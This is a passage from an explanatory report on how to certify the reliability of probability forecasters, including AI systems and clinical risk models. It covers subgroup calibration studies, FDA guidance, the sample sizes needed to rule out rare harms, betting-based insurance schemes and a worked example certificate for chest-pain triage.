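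Human forecasters can sometimes beat even well-informed markets. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* found that superforecasters were more accurate than Polymarket on central bank decisions, at the meetings both covered. The company has a commercial interest in that result. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system was about as accurate as the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. One of the system's explanations included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." A system that takes its numbers from the market will usually appear as accurate as the market, but it offers no protection against the market's errors.

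Many of the questions that people ask AI forecasters have no market price to compare the forecast with. Alexander points out that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. No traders have bet on the rate of colds in 2040, for example, or on when the monsoon will start in one farmer's district.

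## Certifying probability estimates for high-stakes use

Medicine is a good field for asking what a forecaster's certificate could guarantee. Nobody trades contracts on whether a particular patient will have a heart attack, but hospitals have millions of records of patients who did or didn't. A certificate here is a document that names a forecaster and a use, and states which tests the forecaster passed and within what limits. Most of the clinical models below are formulas or small machine-learning models, not language models, but they can fail in the same way as the forecaster that gave 70% to every question. Their forecasts can match the outcomes overall but be wrong for patients a doctor could identify in advance.

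### Right in total, wrong for identifiable patients

*Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, a 2026 study of stroke patients in northern Israel, is a small example. Its model of 487 patients' risk of dying in hospital predicted 41 deaths, and 41 occurred. But it predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, of whom 31 died, and 15.6 among Arab patients, of whom 10 died. The matching totals are not evidence of accuracy, because the researchers fitted the model to these same patients, which normally forces the totals to agree. The gap between the groups is also uncertain. Arab patients had 0.64 times as many deaths as predicted, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 1.19.

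In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) examined two established risk formulas, one for heart disease and stroke and one for bone fractures, on more than a million patients each. Both were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many subgroups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. The researchers then applied a version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' correction algorithm. How closely average predicted risk matched actual risk had varied between subgroups, and the algorithm reduced that variance by 98.8% for the heart formula and 94.3% for the fracture formula.

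According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, Barda and colleagues tested the corrections on the 30% of patients they had held back and used only subgroups of at least 5,000. All the patients came from one Israeli health fund, so the study doesn't show how well the corrections would work elsewhere.

The American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations in 2023 to predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease without using race. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions with the outcomes of 542,848 adults in Southern California. The table gives predicted risk divided by observed risk, so 1 is ideal. The full equation adds blood sugar, neighbourhood deprivation and a sign of kidney damage, where the records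 include them.

| Group | Adults | Basic equation | Full equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Asian, all groups | 110,855 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 | 1.07 |

If these ratios held at every level of risk, a forecast of 10% from the basic equation would correspond to an actual risk of about 7% for a Korean adult and 12% for a White adult. The extra data corrected most of the error for Asian adults but made the underestimate for White adults much worse. Some of that underestimate may be because the researchers counted the roughly 30% of people with no recorded smoking status as non-smokers.

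Yan, Bacong and colleagues found a similar pattern among 361,778 patients in Northern California (*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations Among Disaggregated Racial and Ethnic Subgroups*, 2025). Observed risk rose by 0.73 points for each point of predicted risk among Chinese patients and by 1.18 among White patients. The ideal is again 1, but here a lower figure means that the equations overestimate risk. For Filipino patients, Yan and colleagues found a clear overestimate (0.77), while Au and colleagues found only a slight one. Both papers conclude that the equations perform well overall, but a certificate that repeated only this conclusion would be of little use to a Korean patient.

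A model that is right on average in every group can still be wrong at particular levels of risk. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026), predicted and observed events matched almost exactly for Black, White, female and male patients. But the typical error across risk levels was 1.5 percentage points for Black patients, slightly larger than the 0.8 to 1.2 for the other groups. The model was therefore multiaccurate, as defined earlier, but not perfectly multicalibrated.

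### What recalibration changed

In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) tested multicalibration on models that predict which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. They used 160,016 visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 to a children's hospital. The table gives the average calibration error across groups defined by combinations of race, ethnicity and gender.

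| Correction | Adult data | Children's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| For each characteristic separately | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| For combinations of characteristics | 0.065 | 0.080 |

The models remained almost as good at distinguishing patients who needed a bed from those who didn't. But the remaining errors were well above the tolerance of 0.01 the researchers had set for the algorithm. One likely reason is that they allowed it to correct groups with as little as 0.1% of the data. With half the adult visits used for training, that is about 80 visits, too few to estimate an admission rate near 30% more precisely than about 5 percentage points either way. Small samples also inflate the measured error. A certificate should therefore report the error on new patients rather than the tolerance the developer chose.

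Recalibration can also change who gets care. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) examined a model that five New York hospitals used to refer patients to dietitians. Its forecasts were off by an average of 19 percentage points (24 for women, 15 for men). A standard recalibration reduced the average error to about 1 point. But the share of malnourished patients the model flagged fell from 75% to 35%, apparently because its forecasts came down while the threshold for flagging a patient stayed the same. Anyone who recalibrates a model should therefore review the threshold too.

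*Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) warns against correcting a model without asking why it was wrong. Suppose doctors diagnose heart disease less often in one group because its members have less access to care. The records will then show fewer cases than the model predicted, and correcting the model to match them will lower its forecasts for people whose real risk hasn't changed.

### What regulators ask for

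In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, asks manufacturers to test AI devices on data that represent the intended patients. Developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data. The FDA also warns that users may not be able to see how a device performs on different subtypes of a disease.

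These are sensible conditions for a certificate, but they don't guarantee that the probabilities are right. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a law firm's summary, lists the draft's main performance measures, which include sensitivity (the share of real cases a device catches), specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and how well it ranks patients by risk. A device can do well on all of these even if only 10% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the event. The draft also refers to analysis by subgroup. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline, asks researchers who publish prediction models to report calibration and results in key subgroups, but it doesn't cover what a hospital may use.

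The draft is not binding. An FDA agenda put the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking how to evaluate devices built on generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards. Such devices would include a language model that forecasts a patient's risk.

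Updates are a particular problem for AI forecasters, because a new version may be weak on different subjects from the old one. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changing an approved device generally requires a further application. A manufacturer can avoid reapplying if the change follows a plan agreed with the agency in advance and the device remains safe and effective.

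### How many cases a rare harm requires

Suppose a hospital wants to be confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the patients it sends home will die within a month. It follows n test patients and none of them die. If the real death rate were p and the cases were independent, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 or more with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that

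0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The betting test gives the same number, 2,995. A bettor who starts with 1 and always stakes everything on survival at a price of 0.999 has 20 after that many survivals in a row.

If some patients die, the hospital needs more cases to support the same claim:

| Deaths observed | Cases needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
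| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A plan that requires 3,000 cases with no deaths will often reject a safe forecaster. If the real death rate is one in 2,000, half the limit, the chance that all 3,000 patients survive is only 22%. Allowing a few deaths in a larger sample gives a safe forecaster a better chance of passing.

The result applies only to the average risk in the group tested. If 30 of the 3,000 patients each had a 5% risk of dying, there would still be a 21% chance that all 30 survived. To make the same claim about patients with diabetes, the hospital needs about 3,000 event-free cases among them. If they make up 2% of its patients, it must follow 150,000 patients in all. One patient can count towards several overlapping subsets, but 20 separate subsets need 60,000 cases. To be 95% confident that all 20 claims are true, the hospital needs about 6,000 cases in each subset.

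Cases from the same hospital provide less evidence than independent ones, because a staff shortage or an infection can affect many patients at once. Supporting a forecast of one in a million would take about three million event-free cases.

### How a sound certificate can stop protecting users

Even if an evaluator has done all this correctly, the certificate may stop protecting users if they act on only some of the forecasts, if the patient population changes, or if someone picks the cases on which the forecaster is weakest.

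A forecaster can pass a calibration test and still mislead people who act only on forecasts above a threshold. Suppose 10,000 patients all have a real risk of 10%. The forecaster gives 10% to 9,500 of them but 25% to the other 500, because of random variation in their test results. The share-weighted calibration error is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, so the forecaster passes at a tolerance of 0.01. But doctors who treat only patients with a forecast above 20% will treat only the 500 whose risk was overestimated. They will expect 125 of these patients to fall ill without treatment, when about 50 would.

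Calibration protects these users only if the evaluator checks the forecasts above the threshold separately and applies the tolerance to those patients alone. Gopalan and colleagues cite a result that supports checking intervals of forecasts in this way. If a user may reinterpret the forecasts but must keep them in the same order, doing so can reduce the average loss by at most twice the largest share-weighted error on any interval. That loss is averaged over all patients, so it can look small even when the treated patients bear all of it.

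Once doctors act on the forecasts, the outcomes become harder to interpret. If treatment halves the risk, patients whose untreated risk was correctly forecast at 30% will fall ill only 15% of the time, and the forecasts will look too high. The evaluator therefore needs outcomes from a period when doctors didn't see the forecasts.

Multicalibration still holds when the mix of named patient subsets changes, provided that the tolerance applies within each subset. If the tolerance instead weights each subset's error by its share of patients, a forecaster could pass with an error of 50 percentage points on 1% of patients, because that adds only 0.5 points to the total error. The same error would add 10 points if those patients came to make up 20%.

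*Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) tested whether corrections for combined subgroups still work on patients from a different place and time, and on a population changed by migration. The corrections still reduced the average error in subgroup risk by 71.8%. But none of the standards protects users if a new drug or virus changes the rates within a subset. Monitoring, such as Farran's method, can detect the change only after enough outcomes have arrived.

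Someone who can choose the questions can exploit a forecaster's errors without waiting for the mix of questions to change. If a bettor or a dishonest insurance customer finds a small group of cases on which the forecaster is off by 30 points, they can ask only about those cases and gain an average of 0.30 per contract.

Multicalibration limits how much an attacker can exploit the forecaster on subsets the evaluator named. Outcome indistinguishability extends this protection to any weakness that a named class of tests could find. The version whose tests can query the forecaster most closely matches an attacker, who can also try out questions before choosing one. If outcomes arrive quickly, the forecaster can also limit exploitation by adjusting its prices in response. None of these methods protects against someone with better information, so a forecaster that accepts bets also needs a limit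 on the stakes.

The forecaster's owner may be the one who distorts its probabilities. An airline, for instance, has a reason to understate the chance of delays. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) raises the related concern that powerful companies could use forecasts to shape events as well as predict them.

### A forecaster that insures its users

*Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2020) proposes a different kind of protection, in which the forecaster pays for its errors. In the paper's example, Alice is considering a medical product. She gains $10 if it works and loses $2 if it doesn't. The forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so her expected gain is $4, but she can't tell whether the 50% is right for her.

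Alice therefore offers the forecaster a bet. If the product works, she pays $6, and if it doesn't, she receives $6. The bet is fair at the forecast probability, so the forecaster should accept it. She now ends up with $4 either way.

| Real chance that the product works | Alice's expected gain without the bet | Her gain with the bet | Forecaster's expected gain from the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$0.80 | $4 | −$4.80 |
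| 50% | $4 | $4 | $0 |
| 90% | $8.80 | $4 | $4.80 |

If the forecast was too optimistic, the forecaster pays. If it was too pessimistic, Alice gives up the difference.

The same method works for any decision with two possible outcomes. Let ℓ(1) be the user's loss if the event happens and ℓ(0) the loss if it doesn't, given the action they chose. The user sets the stake at b = ℓ(1) − ℓ(0), and the forecaster pays b(y − P), where P is the forecast and y the outcome. The user's loss after the payment is

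ℓ(0) + by − b(y − P) = ℓ(0) + bP.

The outcome y has dropped out, leaving the loss the user would expect if the forecast were right. Zhao and Ermon point out that ordinary calibration doesn't provide this. In their experiments, even a calibrated forecaster almost always gave individual users the wrong expected loss.

Someone who already knows the product won't work can exploit the scheme by making the same bet and collecting $6. To protect itself, the forecaster adds a margin c to its probability and reduces every payment by |b| × c. For Alice, |b| is 12, so a margin of 5 percentage points costs her $0.60 and leaves her with $3.40. The forecaster widens the margin after losing money and narrows it after making money. Zhao and Ermon prove that under this rule the forecaster's average loss tends to zero whatever the users do, so in the long run other users pay for its errors through wider margins.

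The worst-case guarantee becomes useful only after many bets. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average loss is about 0.29 of the maximum stake after 1,000 bets and 0.06 after a million. In simulations, the losses approached zero much sooner, and the margins were usually small.

Zhao and Ermon also simulated an airline that sells insurance against delays, using real flight records from 2015 and invented passengers. The passenger chooses a payout for a delay and pays a premium only if the flight is on time. At a 20% chance of delay and a margin of 2 points, the premium for a $78 payout would be $22. Cautious passengers became more willing to fly, which raised both the airline's revenue and the total benefit to airline and passengers.

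The scheme protects Alice's money but not her health. If the real chance is 10%, she still takes a product that probably won't work. The forecaster must also be able to pay, and one epidemic could trigger enough payments at once to bankrupt it before everyone is compensated.

### Comparing the standards

| Standard | What a pass warrants | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Forecasts match frequencies over the tested mix | Hundreds of outcomes at each forecast level | Errors that cancel between groups |
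| Brier score | Better average accuracy than a named rival | The same questions for both forecasters | Rare events, and who bears the errors |
| Multicalibration | Calibration in every named subset, even if their mix changes | A list of subsets, and enough outcomes in each | Unnamed subsets, and changed rates within named ones |
| Outcome indistinguishability | No test in a named class can refute the forecasts | A class of tests and, for the stronger versions, access to the forecaster | Tests outside the class, and facts nobody recorded |
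| U-calibration | No user would do much better by relying on the base rate | A record of forecasts and outcomes | Errors a user could have corrected |
| Betting test | A particular bettor found no strong evidence of error | Bets placed before the outcomes, and a stated betting rule | Whatever that bettor couldn't see |
| Consistency checks | No sure profit from the related questions asked | No outcomes at all | Any error the forecasts share consistently |
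| Comparison with market prices | Accuracy close to that of informed traders | A busy market on the same questions | Errors the traders share |
| Insurance by betting | The user's financial result matches the forecast | A forecaster that can pay, and a limit on stakes | Harm that money can't repair |

A buyer who only needs decisions that compare well with a few simple rules could ask for omniprediction instead, but would have less assurance about what losses to expect.

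### A certificate for one use

A hypothetical AI forecaster estimates the chance that an adult with chest pain will have a heart attack or die within 30 days. A group of hospitals wants to send patients home without further tests if the forecast is below 0.1%. The forecaster's certificate might read as follows.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Forecaster | One version, with fixed prompts, settings and data sources |
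| Use | Adults with chest pain; sent home if the forecast is below 0.1% |
| Score | Better Brier and logarithmic scores than the hospitals' current checklist, on the same patients |
| Subsets | All patients; women; people over 75; people with diabetes; people with kidney disease |
| Tolerance below the threshold | Fewer than 1 event per 1,000 patients in each subset, with 95% confidence in all five claims together |
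| Sample below the threshold | At least 13,200 patients in each subset, with no more than five events |
| Tolerance above the threshold | Forecasts between 5% and 15% within 3 percentage points on average, with at least 400 patients in each subset |
| Test data | Hospitals that supplied no training data; outcomes from before doctors saw the forecasts |
| Permitted bettors | One bettor for each subset, who sees only the forecasts, the subset labels and past outcomes; they share a starting capital of 1 |
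| Compensation | The company offers the hospitals cover of $1 million per event among patients sent home, priced at the forecast |
| Expiry | After 12 months, after any change to the forecaster, if the hospitals use it for other patients, or when the bettors' total capital reaches 20 |

The sample sizes follow from the arithmetic above. Having 99% confidence in each of the five claims gives at least 95% confidence in all five together. A plan that allowed no events would need 4,600 patients per subset, but if the real rate among patients sent home were three in 10,000, a subset would have a 25% chance of passing. Allowing up to five events among 13,200 patients raises that chance to 79%. For forecasts near 10%, a 3-point gap is twice its standard error in a sample of 400.

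The bettors keep testing the forecasts after the hospitals start using them. Suppose the forecaster gives a 0.03% probability of an event to each patient with diabetes whom it recommends sending home, and the bettor for that subset expects 0.3%. Three events among the first 500 of these patients would raise the total capital above 50, and the certificate would lapse.

The insurance gives the company a reason to look for errors itself. At a forecast of 0.03%, the fair price is about $300 per patient. If the real rate is 0.1%, the company loses about $700 per insured patient on average. The hospitals could exploit this by insuring only the patients whose risk they think the forecaster has underestimated, so the contract should require them to insure everyone they send home on the forecaster's advice.

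Such a certificate would require a lot of data. If people with kidney disease make up 10% of the patients sent home, the evaluator needs 132,000 patients below the threshold. Lett and colleagues' larger dataset had 160,016 visits for all conditions, collected over nine years, so the evaluator would have to pool records from many hospitals. Even then, a woman over 75 with diabetes would belong to four of the five subsets, but the certificate would not cover that combination. Covering it would take at least 13,200 patients like her.
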